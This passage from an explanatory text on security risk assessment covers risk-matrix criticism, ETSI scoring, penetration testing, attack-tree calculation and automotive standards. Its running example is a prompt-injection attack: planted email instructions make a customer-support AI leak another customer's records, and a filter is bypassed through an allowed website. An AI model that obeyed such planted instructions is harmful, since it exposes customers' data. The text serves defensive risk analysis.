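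In ETSI's example, the countermeasure is to send a system's repeated messages less often. This reduces three critical risks to major ones with little impact on the standard, and the countermeasure's result in the spreadsheet is 14. The result has no unit and is useful only for comparison with other countermeasures' results. A result of 28 would not mean twice as much security.

### Criticism of the arithmetic

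A **risk matrix** is a table that combines likelihood and impact into a few classes of risk. The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Such a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can rate the smaller of two risks as more serious.

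Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and begins with the type of scale. On an **ordinal scale** the numbers show only an order, as with places in a race, where third isn't three times first. Krisper argues that multiplying such numbers has no mathematical meaning, and that people accept it only because the labels are digits rather than words such as "high risk" and "moderate impact".

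Krisper repeats an example from Cox about fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard rates the second leak higher because each spill is larger, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. ETSI's adjustment for repeated attacks partly corrects this kind of error, but it has no effect once the impact reaches 3.

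The objection to arithmetic is strongest against the first step of ETSI's method, where the analyst adds points for months of work to points for levels of expertise and secrecy, and one point can decide the class. The tables for threat level and likelihood involve no arithmetic. They record a judgement about each combination of ratings, which is legitimate with ordinal scales, although the judgement may be wrong, and ETSI changed the likelihood table in 2017. The final multiplication has only nine possible combinations of ratings, so ETSI could replace it with a table of classes and lose nothing, but the nine combinations would still need to be in a sensible order.

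Cox also proposed conditions that a sensible matrix should meet, which the blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains in plain terms. Every risk in the top class should be larger than every risk in the bottom class. A small increase in likelihood and impact should not move a risk directly from the bottom class to the top. Risks of equal size should get the same class, at least at the extremes. If likelihood and impact are each divided into three equal bands, only one arrangement of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. Its top class contains only the cell where both ratings are highest, and its bottom class contains the five cells where at least one rating is lowest.

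The ETSI matrix has three critical cells and three minor ones. With equal bands, it meets the first condition but not the second, because a minor cell and a critical cell touch at a corner. For example, at a Low threat level, an attack with a total of 14 and an impact of 2 has a risk of 2, which is minor. If the total falls to 13 and the attacker repeats the attack often enough to raise the impact to 3, the risk rises to 6, and the rating goes from minor to critical without passing through major.

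Cox's arrangement also has drawbacks. If hazards were spread evenly over the nine cells, it would put 12% of random pairs in opposite classes, minor and critical, compared with 22% for ETSI's matrix. It would also put an unlikely catastrophe in the lowest class, which a hospital might reasonably refuse to do. ETSI's matrix separates more risks, but it is more likely to exaggerate the difference between two similar risks.

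Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises, because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. It is hard to know how often this applies to computer security. Organisations tend to protect their most valuable assets best, which makes the worst attacks less likely. But ETSI points out that valuable assets also attract motivated attackers, which makes such attacks more likely.

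Defenders reply that a matrix is only a means of ranking. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says one advantage of a matrix is that it quickly shows the most significant issues, so that attention can go where it will do the most good. Talbot, a risk practitioner, argues that people rarely use a matrix for the analysis itself; they assess likelihood and consequences first, and may then use the matrix to set priorities. He adds that many critics have used matrices badly or had poorly designed ones.

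This defence fits part of ETSI's method. Even without exact probabilities, a score of 9 for the support assistant is a good reason to look at prompt injection before a risk that scored 2. But ETSI requires "a quantified measure of the risks", not just a ranking, and uses the risk classes to compare countermeasures. Cox warns against using a matrix's categories to allocate resources in this way. The analyst also has to decide when the remaining risk is acceptable. A ranking isn't enough for that, because even the lowest-ranked risk may be too dangerous to accept.

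Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges of real quantities, such as money lost per year. His research group is developing a tool that does this using attack trees, so he has a stake in the alternative. This approach also requires estimates that a designer may not have, particularly before a system exists. For an early design, ETSI's scores seem adequate for finding the obvious problems, but too coarse for choosing between two expensive countermeasures.

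### Checking the estimates by testing

In December 2025 ETSI extended the method to **penetration testing**, in which testers try to break into a system to find out whether an attack works. The new part of the standard tells developers how to prepare for a Common Criteria evaluation. It links the attack-potential totals to the scheme's five levels of vulnerability analysis, called AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and to the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act:

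| Points needed for the attack | System withstands an attacker with | Common Criteria level | EU level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | No rating | None | Basic |
| 10–13 | Basic potential | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | Substantial |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic potential | AVA_VAN.3 | High |
| 20–24 | Moderate potential | AVA_VAN.4 | High |
| Over 24 | High potential | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

The evaluator must run penetration tests at the strength that matches the level. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator mainly searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests those, while at the top levels the evaluator searches methodically, including through the design documents and the implementation. One successful attack can be enough to fail a product. In an example from Common Criteria, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and the product fails because a tester breaks it with an attack rated at 21 points. The support assistant would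 fail at every level if a tester used an email attack rated at 4 points to make it leak an account.

A test of this kind can replace some of the guesswork. If an analyst estimates that an attack takes two months and a tester succeeds in three days, the estimate was wrong. A failed test is weaker evidence, because another tester might have succeeded. Testing also doesn't measure how motivated real attackers are or how much harm they would do. Evaluators often estimate what the exploitation would require instead of carrying out the whole attack.

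ETSI has no standard for conducting penetration tests and refers developers to outside guides. It describes five phases of a test: gathering information, discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them, moving further into the system, and reporting. At a minimum, it expects developers to show that they have dealt with every publicly listed vulnerability that affects the system. It also tells them to assume that the system will be vulnerable whatever they do, and expects a penetration test without limits to succeed.

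The results also go out of date. ETSI warns that a system that can resist attackers of High potential when it is released may later resist only those of Basic potential, because people refine attacks and distribute them in forms that need less skill or equipment.

ETSI's analyst rates one vulnerability at a time, so the scores also leave out how vulnerabilities combine, which testers explore when they move further into a system after the first break-in. Common Criteria notes that several vulnerabilities may each suggest high resistance but together deserve a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit. For example, a fraudster might use the support assistant to learn a customer's date of birth, then use that to persuade a human clerk to reset a password. Separate scores for the two steps would not show that the first helps with the second.

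## How an attack tree is built and calculated

An attack tree shows how the steps of an attack combine, which ETSI's scores leave out. The analyst estimates values only for the leaves, then calculates the value of every node above them, using one rule for OR nodes and another for AND nodes.

### Building the tree

The analyst starts with an attacker's goal and draws a separate tree for each one. The root of Schneier's tree for PGP, an email encryption program, is reading an encrypted message. Forging someone's signature would need another tree, though the two could share branches, since a stolen private key helps with both.

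A designer can easily name the attacker's goal before building the tree, but this is hard for a guard who has just seen an intruder on one camera. Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe how to build a tree in that case in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*. They work out which places the intruder could have reached since the sighting, rank the likely targets and build the tree from the routes that lead to those targets in time.

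The analyst then asks how the attacker could reach the goal, and whether the answers belong under an OR node or an AND node. A quick test is whether the attacker can still succeed if one step fails, in which case the steps belong under an OR node. For the first set of branches, *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014) suggests either physical access, software and people, or the stages of a product's life from design to disposal.

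The analyst should label the nodes clearly. Shostack gives an outline of an attack on voting equipment that lists "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" one above the other, without showing that the attacker needs both.

The analyst keeps splitting steps until they are easy to estimate. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) describes the leaves as actions that people can easily understand and quantify. Where to stop depends on who is estimating. A bank with records of past frauds might stop at "bribe a clerk", while a new company might have to consider which clerk and what they earn. Oliveira and colleagues complain that analysts get almost no guidance on how to split a goal or how to tell whether the result is correct. More detail doesn't always help, because every new leaf needs its own estimate.

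Pruning removes duplicates and any attacks that an existing defence prevents. Shostack recommends marking these entries instead of deleting them, so later readers can see that someone considered them. A tester can also check whether an attack marked "impossible" really is.

Finally, the analyst goes back over the tree, asking at each entry whether there is another way to achieve it. Other people can help find missing attacks but may be less useful for arranging them. Shostack describes a team that built trees of threats to American elections. The team collected the threats through brainstorming and reading, then tried to sort them into a tree as a group. This failed, and individuals did the sorting instead.

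A finished tree can become a branch of a larger one. Someone analysing a whole computer system can insert the PGP tree and use only the values at its root.

### Schneier's safe

The attacker in Schneier's safe example can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. The combination may be written down, or the attacker may get it from the owner through bribery, threats or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

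Schneier first marks each leaf as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. The only possible attacks are then cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

He then assigns a cost to each leaf. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. He can then find every attack that costs less than $100,000, which may be all that matters if the contents are worth no more than that. He can also find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, which is a $20,000 bribe. If the person who knows the combination gets a pay rise and the bribe goes up to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, presumably for thugs to make threats.

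Schneier classes the threats as impossible in the first version of the tree but gives them a price in the later one. His values are all only illustrations, but an analyst could easily make the same mistake in practice, because "impossible" often means "too expensive" or "too risky", which depends on the attacker. He notes that bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals may be willing to go to prison.

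### What the tree stands for

Schneier explained the calculation informally, and Mauw and Oostdijk gave it a precise meaning in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2006). In their account, a tree represents a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal. The entries between the goal and the leaves help people organise their ideas but aren't part of the tree's meaning. Their example tree, whose goal is to get a free lunch, represents six attacks, including ordering a meal and then leaving through the bathroom window.

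An analyst can find the set by working upwards:

- A leaf stands for one attack with one step.
- At an OR node, the analyst puts all the children's attacks into one list.
- At an AND node, the analyst takes one attack from each child and merges them, and does this for every possible combination.

An attack can include the same step more than once, because a burglar needs twice as long to break two identical locks as to break one. Two trees that look different have the same meaning if they produce the same set of attacks.

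Calculating a value such as cost takes two operations, one to combine the steps of an attack and one to choose between attacks. For minimum cost, the analyst adds up the leaves of each attack and takes the lowest total. But listing every attack can take a long time. An AND node with ten children, each a choice between two leaves, has only 20 leaves but 1,024 attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that the analyst can skip the list and calculate upwards from the leaves, as Schneier did, if the order and grouping of the entries make no difference and the operations are distributive. For minimum cost, this means:

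x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

The left side combines one step with a choice between two others, and the right side is a choice between two complete attacks. Both give the same cost.

Some reasonable questions don't meet this condition. Suppose a burglar has to climb a fence and then either pick a lock or break a window, and that securing the fence would cost 5, the lock 3 and the window 4. The defender has to stop every child of an OR node but only the cheapest child of an AND node, so a full defence costs min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. An analyst could also draw the same tree as a choice between two complete attacks, fence and lock or fence and window, which gives a cost of min(5, 3) + min(5, 4) = 7. The correct answer is 5, because a secure fence stops both attacks, while the second calculation picks a defence for each attack separately. Mauw and Oostdijk use the cost of defending against every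 attack as their example of a value that analysts can't reliably calculate from the bottom of the tree up.

Because of this and later work on the formal meaning of attack trees, Mantel and Probst (2019) think it is unjustified to call them ambiguous. Oliveira and colleagues still make that criticism, but mainly about what the labels refer to. For example, Mauw and Oostdijk defined how to calculate with a leaf called "Database", but not what an attacker is supposed to do with the database.

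### The rules and an example

In *Quantitative Questions*, Kordy and colleagues ask analysts to specify the quantity, whose it is, how to choose between alternatives and how to combine steps. For example, "What is the lowest cost to the attacker, if no tool can be used twice?" is a better question than "What does the attack cost?", which is too vague to calculate.

These are the rules for the most common questions:

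| Question | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | Lowest value | Sum |
| Success probability, if the attacker takes the likeliest route | Highest value | Product |
| Success probability, if the attacker tries every route | 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities | Product |
| Required skill | Lowest value | Highest value |

The rule for skill takes the highest value at an AND node because someone who can manage the hardest step can manage the others. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) distinguish the two kinds of probability and point out that the chance of at least one attack succeeding doesn't fit Mauw and Oostdijk's scheme, although analysts can still calculate it from the bottom of the tree up. They also show that the usual bottom-up calculation can give a wrong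 total if one step serves two branches.

Suppose an outsider wants to read another customer's records at the company with the support assistant. The outsider could steal a staff password. The alternative is to plant instructions in an email that the assistant reads, and then get the answer sent outside the company. The values below are only illustrative, with costs in hundreds of euros and skill on a scale from 1 to 5:

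| Entry | Cost | Probability | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read another customer's records** (OR) | **4** | **0.262** | **2** |
| Steal a staff password (leaf) | 5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| **Use the assistant** (AND) | **4** | **0.18** | **3** |
| Plant instructions in an email (leaf) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Get the answer sent outside (leaf) | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |

The email route costs 1 + 3 = 4, which is less than the 5 for the password, so the cheapest attack costs 4. The email route succeeds with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the attacker tries both routes and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.82) = 0.262.

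The values at the root don't all describe the same attack. The cost of 4 is for the email route, and the skill level of 2 is for stealing the password. The probability of 0.262 is for an attacker who tries both routes, which could cost 9, while an attacker who can spend only 4 has a probability of 0.18. To avoid mixing up the values, an analyst can carry pairs of them up the tree and drop any attack that is worse than another on both values. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that their method also works for such combinations. An analyst who looked only at cost and probability would drop the password theft, because it costs more than the email route and succeeds less often.

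Suppose the company blocks most outgoing messages, which raises the cost of the last step from 3 to 8. The email route then costs 9, and stealing the password becomes the cheapest attack, at 5. The block adds 5 to the cost of one step but only 1 to the cost of the cheapest attack. Raising the cost of that step to 80 would not increase the minimum any further. To do that, the company has to protect its passwords, which an analyst who scored only the email attack would miss.

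### Steps in a fixed order

The attacker has to plant the instructions before the assistant can send anything, but a plain AND node doesn't record this order. The order makes no difference to the cost or the skill required, but it can affect the time. Steps that an attacker can work on at once take as long as the slowest one, while the times add up if each step has to wait for the one before.

*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines a third kind of node, the ordered AND (SAND), whose children must succeed in a fixed sequence. Analysts had already used such nodes informally. In the paper's example, an attacker has two routes to full control of a file server. The first has three steps in sequence: uploading a list of trusted machines, using that trust to run commands, and exploiting a further flaw to gain full control. These steps take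 3, 5 and 7 units of time, or 15 in total. The second route exploits two flaws in the login system, in any order, which take 8 and 9 units. An attacker who works on both flaws at once needs 9 units, so the second route is faster.

A plain tree can't produce this answer because it applies the same rule to all its AND nodes, and either rule wrongly makes the three-step route look fastest. If the analyst assumes that attackers always work on the steps simultaneously, the tree gives 7 for that route. If the analyst assumes that they always work on one step at a time, the tree gives 15 for the three-step route and 17 for the login route.

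With ordered nodes, an attack is a small diagram of which steps follow which, rather than just a collection of leaves. Jhawar and colleagues prove that two older trees, which have no ordered nodes, are equivalent under the new definition exactly when they were equivalent under Mauw and Oostdijk's.

### Adding the defender

In the customer-records tree, the block on outgoing messages appears only as a higher cost for one leaf. Someone who reads the tree a year later can't tell why the step costs 8, or what would happen if an attacker got round the block. An **attack-defence tree** shows countermeasures as separate nodes. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) allows any node to have one child from the opposing side. The analyst can split a countermeasure into parts, attach an attack to it, then a countermeasure to that attack, and so on.

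Their example is a data centre that protects its customers' data with passwords. Attackers guess passwords by trying words from a dictionary, so the centre requires complicated ones. Employees then write their passwords down or reuse them on weaker systems, and an attacker can look for the note or break into one of those systems. A plain attack tree could include the note as a way in, but it couldn't show that requiring complicated passwords had helped create the problem.

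The analyst swaps the operations when calculating the attacker's costs at a defender's nodes. If any one of several defences can stop an attack, the attacker has to defeat them all, so the analyst adds their costs at the OR node. If a defence works only when all its parts do, the attacker has to defeat only one part, so the analyst takes the lowest cost at the AND node.

The effect of a countermeasure also depends on what is being calculated. In an example from *Quantitative Questions*, an attacker has three ways to attack a server. An insider needs a connection to the internal network (€100) and a colleague's login (€200), a thief can steal the machine (€400), and an outsider has to get past a firewall. To find the minimum cost, Kordy and colleagues assume that the firewall works and remove the outsider's route, so the answer is €300. To find the probability of a successful attack, they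 give every action, including the firewall, a 0.4 chance of success. The outsider then succeeds with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the total for all three routes is about 0.617. Because the firewall is perfect in the cost calculation but fails 60% of the time in the probability calculation, an analyst shouldn't present the two results as describing the same situation.

In the customer-records example, suppose the block stops 80% of the messages that would otherwise get out. The probability for the last step falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and the total from 0.262 to 0.132. The analyst can then add an attack on the block, such as sending the answer through a website that the block allows. If this defeats the block a quarter of the time, the block stops only 60% of the messages, and the total rises to 0.165, which removes a quarter of the block's benefit.

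### Where the values come from

The result can't be more reliable than the leaf values. Schneier expects analysts to research these values and update them as attacks become easier. Some values can come from tests. If a company sent its assistant 100 emails with planted instructions and the assistant followed the instructions in 60 of them, that would support the value of 0.6, at least for attackers who write similar emails.

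Often no measurements exist. Eze and colleagues had no measured costs for their three scenarios (an office building, an industrial complex and a network of connected devices) and assigned the costs and times themselves. They didn't use the costs to rule out any routes. They also tested 66 ways of weighting the factors that identify the likely target. The result was stable when a location's strategic value had at least 20% of the weight in the office building and at least 50% in the industrial complex. The strategic values were also estimates, and changing them could affect the result too.

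An analyst can test an ordinary tree in a similar way. In the customer-records example, the email route is cheapest only if the last step costs less than 4. The estimate is 3, so a fairly small error could change which attack is cheapest.

The values also depend on the attacker. The costs in O'Reilly's *An Alternative* are for an attacker who hires other people for each task. For an attacker with the necessary skills, time might be a better measure than money. An analyst worried about both kinds of attacker needs two sets of values for the same tree.

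Software can help check whether a step in an attack tree is possible. In *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026) match each leaf to CAPEC, a public catalogue of 558 attack patterns. They write down what the attack requires, then check whether a description of the system meets those requirements, with and without a countermeasure. In their tree for a satellite that docks with another craft, an attacker can falsify the camera data until the operator adds authentication to the camera's connection. The method needs patterns that list both prerequisites and consequences, and only 349 of the 558 do. An attack can also look impossible because the description of the system omits a detail, so they report only that an attack is blocked under that description, not that the system is secure.

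### Why independence matters

Calculating with probabilities also requires an assumption of independence. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.3 is correct if the success of one step doesn't affect the chances of the other, but an assistant that follows planted instructions may also be more willing to send out the answer. If 0.3 is the overall success rate of the last step, and that step works only when the planted instructions have worked, the email route succeeds 30% of the time instead of 18%. If the two steps never work on the same occasion, the route never succeeds. Without assuming independence, the total could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 for the same three leaf values.

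The analyst can avoid part of the problem by defining the last leaf as the chance of getting the answer out once the instructions are in place. Multiplying is then correct by definition, but the two routes may still depend on each other. Suppose the company's security staff are alert on half of all days and stop both routes. On the other days, the password theft succeeds with a probability of 0.2 and the email route with 0.36. The routes' average probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.18, but the chance that at least one route succeeds falls from 0.262 to 0.244.

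That is a small difference, but repeated attempts can produce a much larger one. If each email has a 0.18 probability of succeeding, and the emails are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 0.86. But if the assistant resists the first email because of how its developers trained it, it may well resist the other nine for the same reason.

In *Quantitative Questions*, Kordy and colleagues warn that analysts shouldn't calculate probabilities from the bottom up in a tree with dependent actions. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer instead combine the attack-defence tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events affect the probabilities of others. The analyst no longer has to assume that actions are independent, but has to estimate more values, because an action that depends on two others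 needs a separate probability for each combination of their outcomes.

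## Attack trees in other security standards

Security risk standards and guidance for carmakers, aircraft makers and government agencies often start from a harm or an attacker's goal instead of a list of threat types. Attack trees suit this approach but are usually optional. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cars, requires analysts to find the routes an attack could take but lets them choose the method. American and British government guidance lists attack trees as one of several techniques.

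### Road vehicles

According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), EVITA, a European research project on car electronics, combined attack trees with a rating of attack potential in 2009. An EVITA tree has the attacker's goal at the top, the methods below it, and attacks on individual parts of the car as its leaves. Analysts rated the leaves, worked out a rating for the goal, and combined it with the severity of the harm to decide which security requirements mattered most.

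In 2016 SAE International, an association of engineers, published the guidebook J3061, which described EVITA's method and attack trees, among other techniques. ISO/SAE 21434 replaced it in August 2021 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021).

An analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 starts with a **damage scenario**, which is a harm to a road user. The analyst then describes a **threat scenario**, which names the asset and what goes wrong with it. The analyst must also find **attack paths**, which are sequences of actions that would bring about the threat scenario. In the unofficial copy of the text on Vicky's Page, a personal website, attack trees appear only in a note, as an example of working down from the threat scenario. The analyst may instead work up from known vulnerabilities.

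A similar note on threat scenarios suggests ETSI's TVRA method, EVITA and STRIDE, Microsoft's set of six threat types, which includes spoofing, tampering and denial of service. The car standard therefore has a use for both kinds of tree, with a classification for finding threat scenarios and an attack tree for finding attack paths. Breier and Hou warn against mixing threat scenarios with attack paths. The loss of a secret key is a threat scenario, while measuring a chip's power consumption to work out the key is a method and belongs in the attack path.

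### The headlamp example

The standard's worked example is a headlamp system, which Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) adapt in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. A control unit sends "on" and "off" requests to the headlamp switch over the car's internal network. A gateway connects that network to other units, including a navigation unit with Bluetooth and cellular connections.

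The damage scenario is that the headlamps go off while someone is driving at night at medium speed, and the car hits a narrow object such as a tree. The asset is the message that controls the lamps, and the property at stake is its integrity. In the threat scenario, a false signal takes the place of the real one. The attack path has four steps, which would look like this in an attack tree:

- Switch off the headlamps with a false signal (AND)
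  - Take over the navigation unit through Bluetooth
  - Make the navigation unit send malicious control signals
  - Have the gateway forward them to the headlamp switch
  - Imitate a request to turn the lamps off

The analyst next rates the feasibility of the whole path as high, medium, low or very low. The simplest method is based only on how far away the attacker can be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a wide network, medium for one from nearby, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical contact. Bluetooth has a short range, so this path has medium feasibility.

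A crash into a tree has a severe impact on safety. The standard's example matrix combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The headlamp attack has a risk value of 4. A second attack in the example floods the network with messages so that the lamps stay on low beam. Its feasibility is low and its impact is moderate, so its risk value is 2.

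If an attacker could also take over the navigation unit through its cellular connection, the tree would need an OR node above the two routes. The cellular route would have high feasibility, and because the standard suggests rating a threat scenario by its most feasible path, the risk would rise to 5. Securing only Bluetooth would then leave the risk at 5, because the cellular route would still be open.

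The company uses the risk value to decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or retain it. If the company retains or shares the risk, it has to record its reasons and keep monitoring the risk. But there is no risk value at which the company must act. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, criticise this gap because two companies could treat the same risk differently and both comply.

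### How the method changes the rating

The standard offers two other ways to rate feasibility. One uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The other adds up points for attack potential, as ETSI does, but with fewer steps on the time scale. Under the example values, 0 to 13 points mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. These labels run in the opposite direction to those in ETSI's table, where "High" means that the attack is difficult.

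ETSI also considers attackers' motivation and capability when estimating likelihood. The car standard uses feasibility instead of likelihood, which avoids the least certain of ETSI's estimates. However, an attack that nobody has a reason to carry out can then get the same risk value as one that would be very profitable for thieves.

Breier and Hou compare the three methods on attacks against the car's hardware. In one, the attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at a chip at the moment it checks whether a software update is genuine, so that the check fails to stop a false update. The points depend heavily on who the attacker is and whether someone has already published the technique:

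| Attacker | Points | Feasibility | Risk if impact is major |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | Very low | 1 |
| Car owner repeating a published attack | 11 | High | 4 |
| Workshop repeating it | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| Stranger who must remove and replace the part unnoticed | 21 | Low | 2 |

Breier and Hou chose the points themselves from published attacks, so another analyst might get different totals. But the chip and the attack are the same in all four rows, so the range is a serious problem for anyone who sees only the final rating.

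The other two methods give one answer for all four attackers, but not a more useful one. Both rate every attack that needs physical contact as very low. In the CVSS method this follows from the formula, which multiplies four values:

E = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

An attack that needs physical access always gets a very low feasibility rating. Physical access has a value of 0.20, and the other three values multiply to at most 0.556. With the formula's constant of 8.22, the exploitability score E can't exceed 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 is rated very low. A key that anyone can read through an unlocked test port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested secure chip.

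Analysts also have to decide how to rate a path with several steps. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates a path by its hardest step, whereas Breier and Hou consider what the attacker needs for the whole path. Suppose the first step takes an expert three weeks with ordinary tools (4 + 6 = 10 points), and the second takes a proficient person a day with custom-built equipment (3 + 7 = 10 points). If the analyst rates the path by its hardest step, it scores 10 points, which means high feasibility. But the attacker needs the three weeks, the expert and the equipment to complete the attack, so the better rating is 17 points (4 + 6 + 7), which means medium feasibility.

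### Aircraft and general guidance

The security guidance for aircraft is ED-203A in Europe and its equivalent, DO-356A, in the United States, both from 2018. The analysis starts from a harmful effect on the aircraft's safety and identifies the attacks that could cause it. An attack tree can record the routes those attacks take. The analysis informs the decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable for certification. More severe effects need stronger protection.

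IEC 31010 (second edition, 2019) catalogues techniques for assessing any kind of risk, from financial losses to industrial accidents. Oliveira and colleagues mention fault trees and bow-tie diagrams among its entries. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The analyst chooses a technique that suits the question, and the input and result depend on that choice. For example, a fault tree can produce a probability, while a bow-tie diagram may have no numbers. Either can help an organisation decide whether a risk needs treatment.

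The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more specific guide to information security, SP 800-30. The current edition, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, dates from 2012. In its method, the analyst identifies who or what could cause harm, the events they could set off, the vulnerabilities involved and the impact. The guide permits "more rigorous" techniques based on graphs, and a footnote names attack trees for deliberate threats and fault trees for other kinds.

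NIST warns that pairing each threat with a single vulnerability can be a problem when estimating likelihood, an objection that could apply to ETSI's practice of rating one vulnerability at a time. An attack tree avoids this problem but can generate many nearly identical scenarios, so NIST expects analysts to select a reasonable subset.

An analysis under the NIST guide can produce a label from very low to very high or a score from 0 to 100. The guide does not set a formula for combining the factors. The result may affect a single product's design, an organisation's choice of security controls or its overall spending. NIST points out that an analyst can miss risks because of where the analysis starts, and suggests adding a second starting point. This is a good reason to use a classification as well as an attack tree. For example, an analyst who asks only how someone could turn off the headlamps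 won't find a threat to the driver's privacy.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the least prescriptive about attack trees, because organisations can follow its risk framework without drawing one. In 2023 it refreshed its risk guidance with an eight-step framework and a "toolbox" of techniques. According to UKAuthority, the framework draws on the ISO/IEC 27005 standard, and the toolbox includes attack trees, threat modelling and imagined scenarios.

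Notes from a 2017 *Attack Trees Workshop* give some idea of how the NCSC was already using attack trees. Its analysts looked across the whole business, listed what an attacker would have to do to reach a goal, and used the tree to find where security controls would give the best value. This doesn't always require a number for the attacker's overall goal. If every route passes through the same login page, the tree shows that the page is worth protecting, even if nobody can estimate the probability of an attack.

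### Why the notation stays open

NIST argues that no single risk model could meet the needs of all the organisations that use its guide. Some worry mainly about attackers and others about floods or equipment failures, and the same organisation may know a lot about an old system but little about a new one. Carmakers also know little about a new system early in its design. Engineers may know that a car will have Bluetooth but not which chip or software it will use, so they can't list the exact steps of an attack, and a detailed attack tree would be mostly guesswork.

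Another reason is that building attack trees usually takes intensive work by experts, as *Requirements for the Automated Generation of Attack Trees* (2022) notes. A compulsory tree for every threat scenario would be hard to justify for something as simple as a reading light.

This freedom makes it harder to compare two suppliers. Costantino and colleagues analyse a system for electric windows, where an attacker disables the sensor that stops a closing window when it meets a hand. They replace the standard's example points with a scale from 1 to 4 for each factor. The standard allows companies to use their own scales if they map them to the standard's ratings. But the two scales give different results for the same attack:

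| Factor | Attack on the window sensor | Costantino and colleagues' scale | Standard's example scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months | 3 | 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | 3 |
| Opportunity | Moderate | 3 | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **31** |
| **Feasibility** | | **Low** | **Very low** |

The impact is severe, so the example matrix gives a risk of 3 on the first scale and 2 on the second. Two suppliers who agreed on every fact about the attack could therefore report different risks, and a carmaker might wrongly conclude that one had the safer window. The scales differ most for easy attacks. On Costantino and colleagues' scale, an attack's feasibility is high only if all five factors have the lowest possible score.

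Marques and colleagues meet a similar problem when they score the headlamp attack with their method, which takes its ratings from CAPEC, the public catalogue of attack patterns, and get a risk of 3 instead of 4. They attribute the difference to how they calculate feasibility and suggest that their calculation may be more realistic. But their matrix would also give 4 if the impact had the highest rating, so the impact rating explains the difference at least as well. They take that rating from CAPEC's typical severity for a Bluetooth attack, which can't reflect what happens when this car loses its headlamps at night.

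A shared notation would solve only part of this problem. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) proposes attack trees as a way to make attack paths comparable and reusable, and the trees would at least show whether two suppliers had considered the same paths. But in the window example, both suppliers could draw the same tree and still report different risks. The carmaker would learn more from the score for each factor, the scale used and the kind of attacker the supplier assumed.

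A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, may change some of this. It was close to publication in October 2026 and introduces a "targeted attack feasibility", the rating that a product should reach once its protections are in place. A carmaker could put this target in a contract, but it would mean little unless both sides rated attacks in the same way.

An SAE task force is also working on how companies exchange risk analyses, including the format. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the group responsible for ISO/SAE 21434, says in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) that the task force's results may go into the standard's second edition. The group plans to add guidance for suppliers and at least two worked examples, so that readers don't treat a single example as a blueprint. Krzeszewski expected work to begin in 2026 and take more than three years, so the 2021 edition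 is likely to remain in force until at least 2029.

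## What a single hierarchy assumes and where it fails

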